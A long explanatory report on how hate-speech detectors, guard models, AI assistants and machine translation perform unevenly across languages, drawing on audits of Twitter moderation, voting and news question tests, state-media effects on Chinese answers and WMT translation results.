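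All the detectors were more useful for sorting tweets than for making decisions about them. Half of the hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% of scores, and the researchers argue from a staffing simulation that this is good enough to direct human reviewers to the right posts. Outsiders could not test Twitter's own detection software, so the results show what a platform could have done with public tools in each language. Twitter may have done better or worse.

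### Whether hateful tweets came down

Five months after the tweets appeared, Tonneau and colleagues checked which ones were still online. Of the 706 hateful tweets in the random samples, 144 (20%) were gone. The share ranged from 9% in Portuguese to 26% in English, and it was higher in Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish than in French, German and Spanish. The effect of hate on the chance of removal did not differ significantly between languages. This is good evidence against the idea that platforms enforce their rules in English and neglect other languages.

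This result is weaker evidence that enforcement was equal, because with between 32 and 181 hateful tweets per language, the test could detect only gaps of about 18 to 26 percentage points or more. If Twitter had removed 25% of hateful tweets in one language and 15% in another, the test would probably have missed the difference. A second version of the test, on the third of the sample that also had labels for scams and adult content, found a significant difference overall, but no single language differed significantly once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

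It is also unclear how many of the 144 tweets Twitter took down. In 83 cases the tweet had disappeared but the account remained, and Twitter's data do not show whether the company or the author deleted it. Hateful tweets disappeared only 2.6 percentage points more often than comparable tweets, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was 29 points for scams and 17 for adult content. If Twitter rarely removed tweets for being hateful, similar rates across languages would reflect equal neglect. Hateful tweets in German were no more likely to disappear, although German law then required platforms to remove illegal hate speech. Leaked documents suggest that Facebook also removed little hateful content, about 5% in 2021.

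Account suspensions are clearer evidence, because only the platform can impose them. Twitter suspended 8.4% of the accounts behind the hateful tweets. The link between posting hate and being suspended did differ significantly across languages, though the researchers could not attribute the difference to any one language. Twitter suspended 27% of all Arabic accounts in the sample, compared with 11% of English and 2% of Spanish accounts, but only 12% of the Arabic accounts that had posted hate. Many suspended accounts were new and had few followers, which suggests they were spam accounts. The data do not show how many suspensions were mistakes, so it is unclear whether Arabic speakers lost legitimate accounts more often than others.

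Even if the same share of hateful tweets were removed in every language, people would still see more hate in some languages than in others, because hateful tweets were more common in those languages. Someone who read 200 tweets a day would see about one hateful tweet a day in French or Turkish, and one every five days in Portuguese.

### Test scores and real posts

Before the audit, Tonneau and colleagues compared detectors' results on the same day's tweets and on functional tests. Functional tests are short, invented sentences, each written to check one skill, such as telling a slur from a harmless use of the same word. The table gives Perspective's average precision on the tweets and the tests, as a percentage.

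| Language | Functional tests | Real tweets |
|---|---|---|
| French | 97% | 38% |
| Spanish | 96% | 34% |
| German | 96% | 19% |
| Portuguese | 95% | 15% |
| Arabic | 90% | 10% |
| English | 95% | 10% |

Perspective scores very well on the tests in all six languages, though slightly lower in Arabic. On real tweets, its Arabic and English scores tie for lowest, and its French score is almost four times as high. The test scores would therefore have been little help to someone choosing a tool who wanted to know which users it would fail.

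Part of the drop occurs because hateful cases make up most of a typical functional test but a tiny share of real posts. Real posts also contain far more borderline material, such as crude jokes and insults with no protected target. The definition of hate also affects scores. This earlier study counted attacks on political groups as hateful, and they made up as much as 66% of German hate. The later audit excluded them, as Twitter's policy did, and the best German score fell from 19% to 12%.

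Test sets remain useful because researchers can use them to check the same skills in each language and can write them for languages that have no labelled random sample. They are better at exposing a weakness than at proving that a detector works. A system that fails on clear, short sentences is unlikely to work on a real feed.

### Stronger systems and a wider gap

Sabadin and colleagues used functional tests to compare five open systems. These were a list of offensive words, a classifier for toxic language and three guard models, which are language models that screen requests to a chatbot for harmful content. Two of the guard models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, one more than ten times the size of the other. The third was PolyGuard, which its developers had trained on all eleven languages.

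The researchers gave each system two sets of cases. The implicit-hate cases were hateful statements without slurs, swearing or open insults. The harmless look-alikes shared features with hate, such as a sentence that quotes an insult to object to it. The main score is the chance that a system rates a random hateful case above a random look-alike. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect system 1. For comparison, the researchers calculated a similar score for the native speakers who had labelled the cases when the tests were built.

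| Language | Qwen3Guard, small | Qwen3Guard, large | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| French | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Polish | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Arabic | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi (in Latin letters) | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

Across five systems and eleven languages, the systems did reliably worse than the native speakers in 51 of the 55 system-language pairs. Three of the four exceptions were the guard models in French, where the human standard was low because the native speakers called 55% of the harmless cases hateful. The fourth was PolyGuard in Dutch.

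In the nine languages where the larger models did better, the average score rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for both the large Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard. Because Arabic and romanised Hindi stayed near chance, the gap between the best and worst languages grew from 0.20 for the small model to 0.29 for the large Qwen3Guard and 0.33 for PolyGuard. No language scored lower with the larger models than with the small one.

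All three guard models date from 2025, and two are the same design at different sizes, so the comparison cannot yet show a trend over time. The extra capability of the larger models did not carry over to two of the languages that most needed it. A model trained differently might do better, as the older toxicity classifier suggests. It was weak in every language, but it scored highest in romanised Hindi (0.64, above all three guard models) and lowest in English (0.52).

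Two of the paper's authors founded Tuteliq, which sells software for detecting harmful behaviour in conversations, and the third advises it. The paper argues that current systems fail because they judge the words of a message rather than what it does, which is the problem Tuteliq's approach is meant to solve. This commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about the explanation. It matters less for the scores, because the researchers used public tests, did not test any Tuteliq product, and released their code and each system's answers for others to check.

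The tests are also limited because the guard models were designed to judge requests to chatbots, not social media posts, and because all the sentences are artificial. None of the eleven languages is low-resource in the strict sense, so the study probably understates the gap for speakers of languages such as Tigrinya or Quechua.

### Two kinds of error in one language

Researchers call flagging harmless posts over-flagging and missing harmful ones under-protection. In the study by Sabadin and colleagues, the word list over-flagged more in English and under-protected more in Arabic. It flagged 53% of the harmless look-alikes in English and only 4% in Arabic, but it missed 61% of the implicit hate in English and all of it in Arabic.

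The same people can be affected both when a moderation system flags harmless posts and when it misses hateful ones. In Arabic, PolyGuard flagged 69% of the harmless posts that resembled hate speech, a higher share than in any other language tested. It also missed 16% of the implicit hate, compared with less than 6% in every other language except Hindi.

Relying on keywords can cause over-flagging. In *AfriHate*, a collection of labelled tweets in 15 African languages, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) found that searching for supposedly hateful Hausa keywords turned up mostly harmless tweets. One such word, *aboki*, means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. Software that treats the word the same way everywhere will either flag northerners for greeting their friends or miss some abuse in the south.

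A platform that published only its rate of wrongful flags could make a badly served language look well treated, because a system that flags few harmless posts may also miss much of the hate. The word list flagged none of the harmless cases in romanised Hindi, the best result of any language, because its Hindi entries are in a different alphabet and matched nothing. All three guard models also flagged fewer harmless cases in Hindi than in any other language, but each missed more of the implicit hate there than in any other language (72%, 77% and 40%).

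### Languages that most tests leave out

The Twitter audit covered only languages that already had hate-speech datasets, which left out most low-resource languages. To help fill this gap, Muhammad and colleagues used trained native speakers to label tweets from 2012 to 2023 as hateful, abusive or neutral. They tested several models on these tweets, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024. They scored each model by its F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the three categories on a scale from 0 to 100.

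Without any sample tweets, GPT-4o scored from 46 in Tigrinya, a language of Ethiopia and Eritrea, to 75 in Yoruba. With 20 labelled tweets in its instructions, it scored from 58 in Hausa to 85 in Swahili. The researchers also took a much smaller model, already trained on African languages, and adapted it using thousands of the labelled tweets. It beat GPT-4o with the 20 tweets in 13 of the 15 languages, scoring 82 against 58 in Hausa and 87 against 66 in isiXhosa. A good part of the error in these languages therefore came from the general model, and examples from native speakers could remove it.

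The number of training tweets does not explain all the remaining differences. Swahili had by far the most (14,760) and the highest score (91), but isiXhosa reached 87 with about 2,500, while Nigerian Pidgin scored only 69 with more than 7,400. The labels may also be less certain in some languages. The people labelling Tigrinya and Somali agreed much less often than those labelling Kinyarwanda and isiZulu, and a model is unlikely to score well when the people labelling its data disagree.

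AfriHate has no English tweets, so it shows large differences among African languages but not how far they lag behind English. The researchers collected many tweets by keyword, and in about half the languages they asked native speakers to pick out likely abuse beforehand. As a result, the share of hateful tweets is much higher than in an ordinary feed. Scores on live posts would probably be lower, as they were for Perspective. The researchers warn against using models built on their data to remove posts automatically.

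*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) did similar work for Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, using functional tests. Language models translated 655 English sentence patterns, native speakers corrected the translations, and local experts chose target groups and slurs relevant to each country. The researchers kept a case only if three native speakers agreed on its label, which left 13,579 cases. Models performed worst on slang and often misclassified replies that oppose hate speech. The paper's abstract names Tagalog as the language with the worst results, but its introduction names Vietnamese. Like other translated tests, these may miss hate speech that has no English equivalent.

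### Myanmar and northern Ethiopia

These errors have mattered most during violent conflict. In 2018 the consultancy BSR, in a study commissioned by Facebook, concluded that the company had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. Amnesty International reported in 2023 that during the war in northern Ethiopia, Meta's moderation systems failed to detect and respond properly to content targeting Tigrayans, while its algorithms spread that content further. Sabadin and colleagues observe that in both countries the people most exposed spoke languages that the systems served least.

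Facebook's two Burmese reviewers in 2015 fit that pattern, but the pattern doesn't establish how many of the failures were due to language. The two inquiries covered the company's whole conduct, including its recommendation algorithms, and did not measure error rates by language. Much of the abuse aimed at Tigrayans could also have been in Amharic, the language of many of their opponents, rather than in Tigrinya. A minority's safety can therefore depend more on how well a platform moderates the languages of neighbouring groups than on how well it moderates the minority's own language.

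### Community Notes in small languages

Moderation by users can also have a language gap. X publishes a community note only if volunteers who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Notes in a language with few raters may never get those ratings.

Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, examined 2.3 million notes and found that X had published 10.9% of them, but only 7.8% of Greek notes and 8.4% of Hindi ones. Greek notes typically received 19 ratings, about half the usual number. When the researchers adjusted for this, the Greek rate rose to 11.7%, close to the average, so the shortfall came mostly from a lack of raters. The Hindi rate stayed below average at 9.3%, for reasons they could not identify.

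Languages with fewer notes did not always have lower publication rates. X published 14.2% of Korean notes, although there were fewer of them than Greek or Hindi notes. The rate was also above average for Turkish, the language on which hate-speech detectors performed worst. Languages differed much more in their number of notes than in their publication rate. There were about 411,000 notes in Portuguese but only 2,540 in Hindi, and most misleading posts in Hindi have no note. The researchers sorted notes by alphabet and special letters, so they probably missed notes in romanised Hindi, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference in numbers.

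### What would show whether the gap is closing

The Twitter audit covers one day, and the test sets compare systems that appeared at about the same time, so neither can show how the gap has changed over time. That would require taking the same measurement at least twice on the same platform, for instance before and after it introduces a new moderation model. Each time, native speakers would need to label a random sample of live posts in every language. Researchers would also need to record wrongful flags as well as missed hate, and separate the platform's removals from users' own deletions.

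The samples would also have to be larger. Researchers need about 200 hateful posts in each language to detect that a platform removes 20% of them in one and 10% in the other. At the rates of hate speech found in the audit, they would have to label about 33,000 French tweets and more than 160,000 Indonesian ones. They could label fewer posts by taking all those that a detector scores as most likely to be hateful and only a sample of the rest. But in a language where the detector is poor, more of the hateful posts will be among the rest, so that sample must be larger.

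Outside researchers cannot easily do this now, since Twitter ended the free academic access that made AfriHate possible. Test sets can cover the languages that a first round leaves out, if their creators keep writing new cases. The English tests that Sabadin and colleagues used have been public since 2021, and newer models may have been trained on the answers.

Progress would mean improvement in the worst-served languages on both kinds of error. A smaller difference between the best- and worst-served languages is not enough, because the difference would also shrink if moderation in French got worse. The gap in moderation would be closing if a second round found that more of the hate in Turkish and Arabic was being removed, that wrongful removals had not risen, and that the difference from French had narrowed.

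## How large the gap is in AI assistants

AI assistants also answer better in some languages than in others, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the questions. On translated exam questions, Anthropic's strongest public model scores nearly as well in Yoruba as in English. On practical questions about voting in the United States, six popular chatbots gave accurate and complete answers 71% of the time in English and 55% of the time in Spanish, even though a great deal of Spanish text is available online.

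### Voting questions in English and Spanish

The voting figures come from *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies disinformation and extremism. In June 2026, five months before the US midterm elections, the researchers tested the free models from six developers. For each of ten states, they wrote 15 ordinary voter questions and five leading questions based on false or disputed claims. Each model answered every question once in English and once in Spanish, with web search available, for a total of 2,400 answers.

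A language model first picked out possible errors, and seven analysts then graded the answers to the ordinary questions against official sources. They counted an answer as accurate and complete only if a voter could safely act on it. If the core of the answer was right but it left out a deadline or a required step, they marked it incomplete.

| Model | Accurate and complete in English | Drop in Spanish (percentage points) |
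|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 89% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 84% | more than 20 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 66% | 10 |
| Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 64% | 14 |
| V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 64% | 24 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 23 |
| All six | 71% | 16 |

The share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish, a drop of 16 percentage points, not the "16 percent" given in ISD's summary. The Spanish rate was nearly a quarter lower than the English rate. ISD also puts the gap at 14 points in one passage, which does not match these rates. The overall difference is far too large to be due to chance, but GPT-5.5's drop could be, since it is based on 150 answers in each language.

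Omissions account for about 64% of the decline. Spanish speakers more often got the right basic answer without the exceptions and deadlines they needed to use it. Outdated or wrong answers were also more common, at 18% in Spanish and 12% in English. Spanish answers were especially poor on the simple question of whether a person can vote by mail in a given state, with only 42% accurate and complete, 35 points below English. Literal translation sometimes made answers worse, for example by confusing polling places with county election offices.

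The gap nearly disappeared on the leading questions, where the models rejected the false or misleading claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. De la Fuente and colleagues think this is because journalists have thoroughly covered and debunked the older claims. Spanish answers were still harder to check, because one in six had no linked source, compared with about 3% in English.

Missing links may also help explain the weaker answers to ordinary questions. When a model cited no sources, probably because it had not searched the web, only a third of its answers were complete, and fewer than one in ten in Spanish. If the lack of searching is the reason, part of the gap has little to do with the models' proficiency in Spanish, and developers could reduce it by making them search as readily in Spanish as in English.

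ISD asked each question only once, although chatbots can answer the same question differently each time. It also chose states with recent rule changes and election disputes, where errors are more likely. Most of these limits affect both languages, so they cast more doubt on the error rates than on the gap between the languages. More seriously, ISD tested five of the six models through the developers' programming interfaces, which may lack the consumer apps' safeguards. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced in October that ChatGPT now drew on official voting information from the organisation Democracy Works, in all languages. Voters who used ChatGPT in November may therefore have had better answers than the June figures suggest.

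### Questions about the Iran war in Persian

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, ran a smaller test in March 2026 for its report *How AI Chatbots Fail Persian Speakers on Antisemitism* (2026). The ADL asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok eight questions about the Iran war and Jews, ten times each in English and in Persian. It reports 800 answers, although that design would produce only 640.

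The ADL found that some Persian answers lacked knowledge the same assistant had shown in English. When researchers asked whether Americans were dying for Israel in the war, Gemini's English answers named the war and mentioned American casualties. Its Persian answers described what American involvement would probably look like if a war broke out, although the war had begun on 28 February. The ADL also found that ChatGPT gave nearly 300 links in its English answers and none in its Persian ones.

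Other answers differed in interpretation. When asked in English whether recent American behaviour had been "Jewlike", Gemini called the word an antisemitic trope. Its Persian answers mostly discussed geopolitical strategy and rarely mentioned antisemitism. Persian has a common derogatory adjective with this meaning, and the ADL suggests that models were trained on many Persian texts that use it and few that criticise it.

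The evidence on interpretation is weaker. The researchers judged the Persian answers from machine translations, and a native speaker checked a random sample of only 20, so some of the hedging could come from the translation. They also applied what they call a Western framework for identifying antisemitism, though Persian speakers reviewed the questions and findings. The findings about missing links and a war described as hypothetical are firmer because both would still be clear in translation. The ADL gives no error rates, so its study can show that a gap exists in Persian but not how large it is.

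### News questions in fourteen languages

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, covered many more languages. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Eighteen of the broadcasters translated the questions from English. The broadcasters' journalists graded 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion. Of these answers, 45% had a significant problem, most often because a claim had no source or the cited source did not support it. One answer in five had a significant problem with accuracy.

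The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another, and the share with a significant accuracy problem ranged from 8% to 40%. Each broadcaster graded only about 120 answers, so some variation by chance is inevitable. If the true rate of significant problems were 45% everywhere, the 23 broadcasters' results would typically fall between about 36% and 54%. The actual range is wider, so chance alone does not explain it.

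Language may not be the cause of the difference in scores. Nearly every broadcaster graded answers in a single language, and its journalists may have been stricter or more lenient than others. Each question also asked the assistant to use that broadcaster's material where possible, so a website that assistants could not read easily would have lowered the scores. The EBU warns that it did not design the study to compare languages. It also writes in its summary of the result that assistants misrepresent news "no matter which language" they work in, but errors could still be more common in some languages than in others.

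Assistants were significantly more likely to give no source links at all when they answered in languages other than English, a difference that can be measured without relying on journalists' judgement. The Georgian broadcaster GPB reported that most answers relied on English-language summaries even when the question asked for GPB's own site. ISD and the ADL also found fewer links in answers in other languages, which makes the gap in links the most consistent result across the three studies. A link is often a user's only practical way to check an answer.

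### Scores from developers and outside researchers

Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page lists scores by language for the company's current models, each as a percentage of the same model's score in English. The scores come from Global-MMLU, a 42-language version of a well-known multiple-choice exam that covers many school and university subjects.

| Claude model | Spanish | Arabic | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
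|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 98.3% | 97.2% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 96.6% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

The scores fall from top to bottom in every column, fastest in Yoruba. The gap is tiny for the strongest model and 13% for the smallest. Free users are less likely to use the models in the top rows. Sonnet 4.6 was the free Claude model when ISD ran its test, so the Sonnet row is probably a better guide to what they get. Even that row may overstate the quality of the free service, because Anthropic ran all the tests at the highest setting for how long a model reasons before it answers.

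Relative scores also understate the gap that users experience. If a model answers 85% of the questions correctly in English, a relative score of 87% in Yoruba means that it answers about 74% correctly. The share of wrong answers rises from 15% to 26%, so a Yoruba speaker would meet about 70% more errors, although the table shows a difference of 13%.

Outside researchers have found a similar order of languages in other companies' models. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 openly available "decision models" in 14 languages. These are language models that developers have adapted to choose between options, such as which tool an assistant should use, and to give a confidence estimate. On the same questions, all 25 were less accurate in every other language than in English. The average loss was below 2 percentage points in Malay, German, Spanish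 and French, between 4 and 5 in Arabic, Hindi and Thai, and more than 7 in Swahili and Tamil.

The models' confidence fell only about half as much as their accuracy. This matters because software often acts on a model's answer only if the model is confident enough, and otherwise passes the question to a person or a better model. Du and colleagues chose a cut-off for each model that let through 5% wrong answers in English. The same cut-off let through 10% in Tamil, which a company that had tested its product only in English would not notice.

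The choice of model can matter as much as the language. Eight of the decision models used Alibaba's Qwen3.8 as their base and lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points in Tamil, while the other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7. The choice of base made little difference in German, Spanish and Malay, so Tamil speakers depend far more than German speakers on which model a company chooses. The English ranking of these models is only a moderate guide to how they perform across the 14 languages.

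Assistants' safeguards against harmful requests have also been weaker in low-resource languages.

### How a translated exam can hide errors

Global-MMLU was translated from English, so every language has the same questions. This makes comparison fair in one respect, since a lower score in Yoruba cannot be due to harder questions. Native tests instead use questions that speakers wrote in their own language, usually about their own country.

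Translated tests miss local knowledge. A model could do well on a Yoruba translation of an American exam and still know little about Nigerian land law or school admissions. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) cites work by Hupkes and Bogoychev, who collected locally written questions in 31 languages and compared them with translated ones. For some combinations of model and language, scores on the two sets differed by more than 20 percentage points. Even within Global-MMLU, model rankings change when researchers count only the questions that depend on cultural knowledge. Anthropic's page does not give a separate score for those questions.

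Machine translation can also make a question easier for a model. Du and colleagues gave their 25 models the same reading-comprehension questions in the English original, a human translation and a translation by a language model. The models answered 98.8% correctly in English, 97.7% in the machine translations and 94.1% in the human ones, so the measured gap was more than four times as large with human translation. In Tamil, the gap was 15.3 points with human translation and 6.2 with machine translation. They suggest that machine translations stay closer to the English wording, which is easier for these models. People who use an assistant write more like the human translators, or in wording even further from the English.

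Native tests, by contrast, can differ in difficulty. If Yoruba speakers write a hard exam and Korean speakers an easy one, the scores can't be used to tell which language the model handles better. It is better to ask the same questions about local matters in both the local language and English. ISD did roughly this, since its English and Spanish questions concerned the same rules in the same states. Its result therefore measures how much reliability a user loses by asking in Spanish more directly than a translated exam would, though it covers only one subject.

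High exam scores can also reflect skill at reasoning more than command of a language. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports that scores on multilingual tests of maths and general knowledge closely followed scores on English tests of the same skills, and that the models reasoned in English whatever language the question was in. A model that got better at maths would therefore score higher in every language without learning more of any of them. When Burkert and colleagues tested grammar directly, most of the models spotted grammatical errors hardly better than chance, even though they wrote fluently.

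### Worse answers and different answers

Some differences between languages are not errors. According to the newsletter post *One Model, Many Personalities*, Anthropic studied its models' behaviour in 309,815 anonymised conversations, spread evenly over three models and the 20 most common languages on its service. Tran (2026) reports in *Why AI behaves differently in different languages* that Claude was warmer and used more polite phrasing in Arabic. Many Arabic speakers might prefer that, and it need not make answers less accurate.

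Political questions are harder to classify. For *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the same questions about Chinese politics in Chinese and in English. Nine people compared the answers without knowing which language each had come from, and in 75.3% of the comparisons they judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China. UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* reports that the rate was no different from chance on questions unrelated to China, so the model was not simply more positive in Chinese.

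The researchers traced the difference to training text. In a large public collection of such text, they found 3.1 million Chinese documents that shared long passages with news that the state had scripted or selected. These made up 1.64% of the collection's Chinese documents, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was 24%. Only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, which suggests that other websites had copied the text widely.

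To test whether state-controlled news could change a model's answers, researchers gave extra training to Meta's Llama 2, which had seen little Chinese. After training on only 6,400 scripted news articles, the model gave a more favourable answer about the Chinese government than the original model almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same events and ordinary Chinese web text also shifted the answers, but by less. This experiment is the strongest part of the argument because the researchers changed the training text themselves. For commercial models, they had to rely on indirect signs, such as the models' ability to complete phrases typical of state media.

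The pattern may extend beyond China. Across 37 countries that each have a language largely confined to that country, commercial models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English if the country had little media freedom. This is a correlation, and other features of those countries could contribute to it. In the 2025 paper *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, all 11 models were more favourable to China in Mandarin than in English. The shift in Portuguese was about a seventh as large and appeared in only eight models, so most of the Mandarin effect does not come from merely using a language other than English.

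Whether the Chinese answers are worse depends on what they lead readers to believe. Waight and colleagues measured how favourable the answers were, not how accurate, and English sources have their own slant, so a Chinese answer could be fairer than the English one on some questions. But when the researchers asked the model they had trained on scripted news whether China is an autocracy, it denied this and cited China's "people's democracy". Such an answer repeats a government's description of itself without naming the source, and a reader who asks only in Chinese has no way of noticing.

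A reasonable test for whether a difference between languages counts as an error is whether the question has an answer that informed speakers of both languages would accept. By that test, a wrong voting deadline is an error in any language, and so is a Persian answer that treats an ongoing war as hypothetical, but a difference in tone is not. Questions about governments often fall in between, and for those it seems better to report that the answers diverge, and in which direction, than to count them as errors.

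More text and larger models generally reduce factual errors in low-resource languages. But Chinese already has a great deal of text, and the pro-government shift in Chinese answers was stronger in larger models. Waight and colleagues repeated several of their tests with current models and found the same pattern. Solomon Messing, a co-author, adds that newer models tend to be even more positive about China in Chinese. A company could therefore close the gap between languages in its models' exam scores while their political answers grew more different.

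### Whether the gap has shrunk since 2024

For major languages, the strongest models have almost closed the gap on translated exams. Claude Fable 5.2 reaches at least 99.4% of its English score in Spanish, French, German, Chinese, Hindi and Arabic. Even Haiku 5.5, the smallest current model in the table, reaches at least 96.6% in each.

It is less clear whether the gap between Spanish and English has shrunk on live questions. Before the 2024 US election, the newsrooms Proof News and Factchequeado ran a test much like ISD's. More than half of the Spanish answers contained wrong information, compared with 43% of the English ones (Fortune, 2024). In ISD's test two years later, 18% of Spanish answers and 12% of English answers were outdated or wrong. Answers in both languages have probably improved a good deal, but the two tests used different questions and rules. In 2024, for example, a broken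 link was enough to make an answer inaccurate, according to Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish*. ISD's 16-point gap also consists mostly of incomplete answers, which the 2024 figures leave out.

A good result in one test is also a poor guide to a developer's next model. In 2024, Google's Gemini was about as accurate in Spanish as in English. In 2026, a newer Gemini had one of the largest drops from English, even though its English answers were the second best of the six. De la Fuente and colleagues doubt that the gap will close by itself as models improve, because the models mostly seemed to have the information they left out. They want developers to check answers for completeness in each language, as in English.

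The evidence of progress is stronger for low-resource languages, which started much further behind. Burkert and colleagues report rapid recent gains in grammar and translation in these languages. They keep their test questions private, so the models cannot have learned the answers in advance. Anthropic's figures for Yoruba and Swahili also suggest that the gap shrinks as models become more capable, but they come from four models on sale at the same time, not from a series over several years.

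However, Du and colleagues found losses in Tamil and Swahili in models in use in November 2026, and more than a fifth of their non-English questions were machine translations, which probably made the losses look smaller. Part of the improvement on exams may also come from better reasoning in English. The three live studies covered Spanish, Persian and mostly European languages, so they cannot show whether a Yoruba or Tamil speaker who asks a chatbot about a local clinic or a school place gets a better answer than in 2024. That seems likely, but the evidence comes from tests that few users' questions resemble.

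### A test that could settle the trend

A convincing measurement would start with questions that speakers of each language wrote about matters in their own country, such as benefits, health services and elections. Researchers would ask each question several times in that language and in English, using the free apps that people use. Graders who read both languages would check the answers against a key from official sources and record false statements, omissions and missing links. Researchers would need to update the key before each round because rules change.

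To show reliably that a gap like ISD's had fallen from 16 to 8 points, researchers would need about 1,050 answers in each language in each round, assuming the answers are independent. ISD's 900 were nearly enough to track the six models together, but its 150 per model were far too few to track a single company. Each additional language would need a sample of about the same size and graders who speak it.

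Developers could do much of this sooner, because they have the models and can pay the speakers. The EBU has asked them to publish their results regularly by language and market. Plain scores on questions originally written in each language would be useful for tracking trends, if published for both the free model and the best one, alongside the English scores. The gap would be closing if answers in Yoruba or Tamil improved faster than English answers to the same questions.

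## How large the gap is in machine translation, and who bears its errors

Machine translation now rivals professional translators in some languages and fails badly in others. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) tested it on the instructions that a Seattle children's hospital gives families when a child goes home. Errors that could affect the child's care appeared in 7% of Spanish passages, whether translated by machine or by professionals. In Somali, they appeared in 92% of machine-translated passages and 13% of professionally translated ones.

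The people who bear such errors are often the least able to notice them. A parent who reads only Somali cannot check translated instructions against the English, and an asylum seeker who does not read English cannot tell whether a machine has translated her statement accurately.

### How researchers score a translation

Automatic scores usually compare a system's output with a human translation, called a reference. The simplest ones count the words or short strings of letters that the two texts share. Newer ones, such as COMET, use a model that predicts human ratings, and some of these need no reference. Human grading is slower. At WMT, a yearly machine translation contest, graders who know both languages mark each error as minor or major and give the passage a score from 0 to 100.

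A translation can score well and still contain a dangerous error. Suppose the reference translation is "Do not take this medicine with alcohol". One system writes "Take this medicine with alcohol", and another writes "Avoid drinking alcohol while using this drug". The first shares five of the reference's seven words and the second only two, so a metric that counts matching words would score the first higher, even though it could hurt someone.

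Newer scores handle synonyms better, but they also miss reversals of meaning. Researchers call an error, such as a lost "not" or a wrong number, critical if it changes the meaning in a way that could have health, safety, legal or financial consequences. According to the review of earlier work in *INVAR-Agri* (2026), the best system in a 2021 contest to detect critical errors in English-to-German translation reached a correlation with the right answers of only 0.55, where 1 would be perfect. In a later test, a strong scoring model failed to detect removed negations. Today's language models may do better, but a hospital can't assume from tests in German that they do so in Somali.

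Wrong names are also rare enough to barely affect an average. In the data behind *REBEAL* (2026), they made up 14.7% of the errors in human translations from Hebrew to English and 16.5% of those in machine translations. Graders marked 38% of the Hebrew name errors as major, but only one of several thousand style errors in a set of English-to-German translations.

Developers can also train a system on the automatic scores. In the 2025 contest, these scores ranked a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT first in all but one language pair, but human graders gave its Egyptian Arabic 3.2 out of 100. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) points out that the system's developers had used automatic scores as a training signal. It also notes that systems tended to write standard Arabic when the task was Egyptian, a mistake that automatic scores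 would probably overlook.

For small languages, the reference translations themselves may be wrong. *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025) rechecked part of FLORES+, a widely used set of these translations, and found 13 critical errors in Jinghpaw, a language of northern Myanmar, compared with four in Japanese and none in Asante Twi.

### Results by language and direction

The table gives human scores from the 2025 contest for translation out of English.

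| Into | Best system | Professional translator |
|---|---|---|
| Bhojpuri | 94.9 | 92.6 |
| Serbian | 94.2 | 88.7 |
| Estonian | 78.8 | 83.1 |
| Icelandic | 77.6 | 87.5 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 77.0 | 78.5 |
| Maasai | 9.8 | 9.6 |

Different people graded each language, so a 79 in Estonian and a 79 in Italian may not mean the same thing. Comparing scores within each row is safer. The best system scored higher than the professional translator in Bhojpuri, a North Indian language with little digital text, but much lower in Icelandic, a national language with plenty of public support.

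The Maasai row is hard to interpret because graders gave the professional translation less than 10 points and agreed with each other less than they did for any other language. Either the professional's work was poor or the grading was unreliable. Kocmi and colleagues call the machine output largely unusable, partly because the systems often produced Swahili instead, an unrelated language that many Maasai also speak.

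The choice of system matters more in some languages than in others, as it did for decision models in Tamil. The systems that people graded scored from 80 to 90 in Ukrainian and from 10 to 78 in Icelandic.

For the largest languages, the older tests have become too easy to be informative. The best systems in the 2024 contest almost always scored between 90 and 100, and *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) found that the top systems made almost no errors when translating from English into Spanish. *North Small Translate* (2026), from the AI company Cohere, describes the 2024 test as nearly solved for high-resource languages and the 2026 test as considerably harder.

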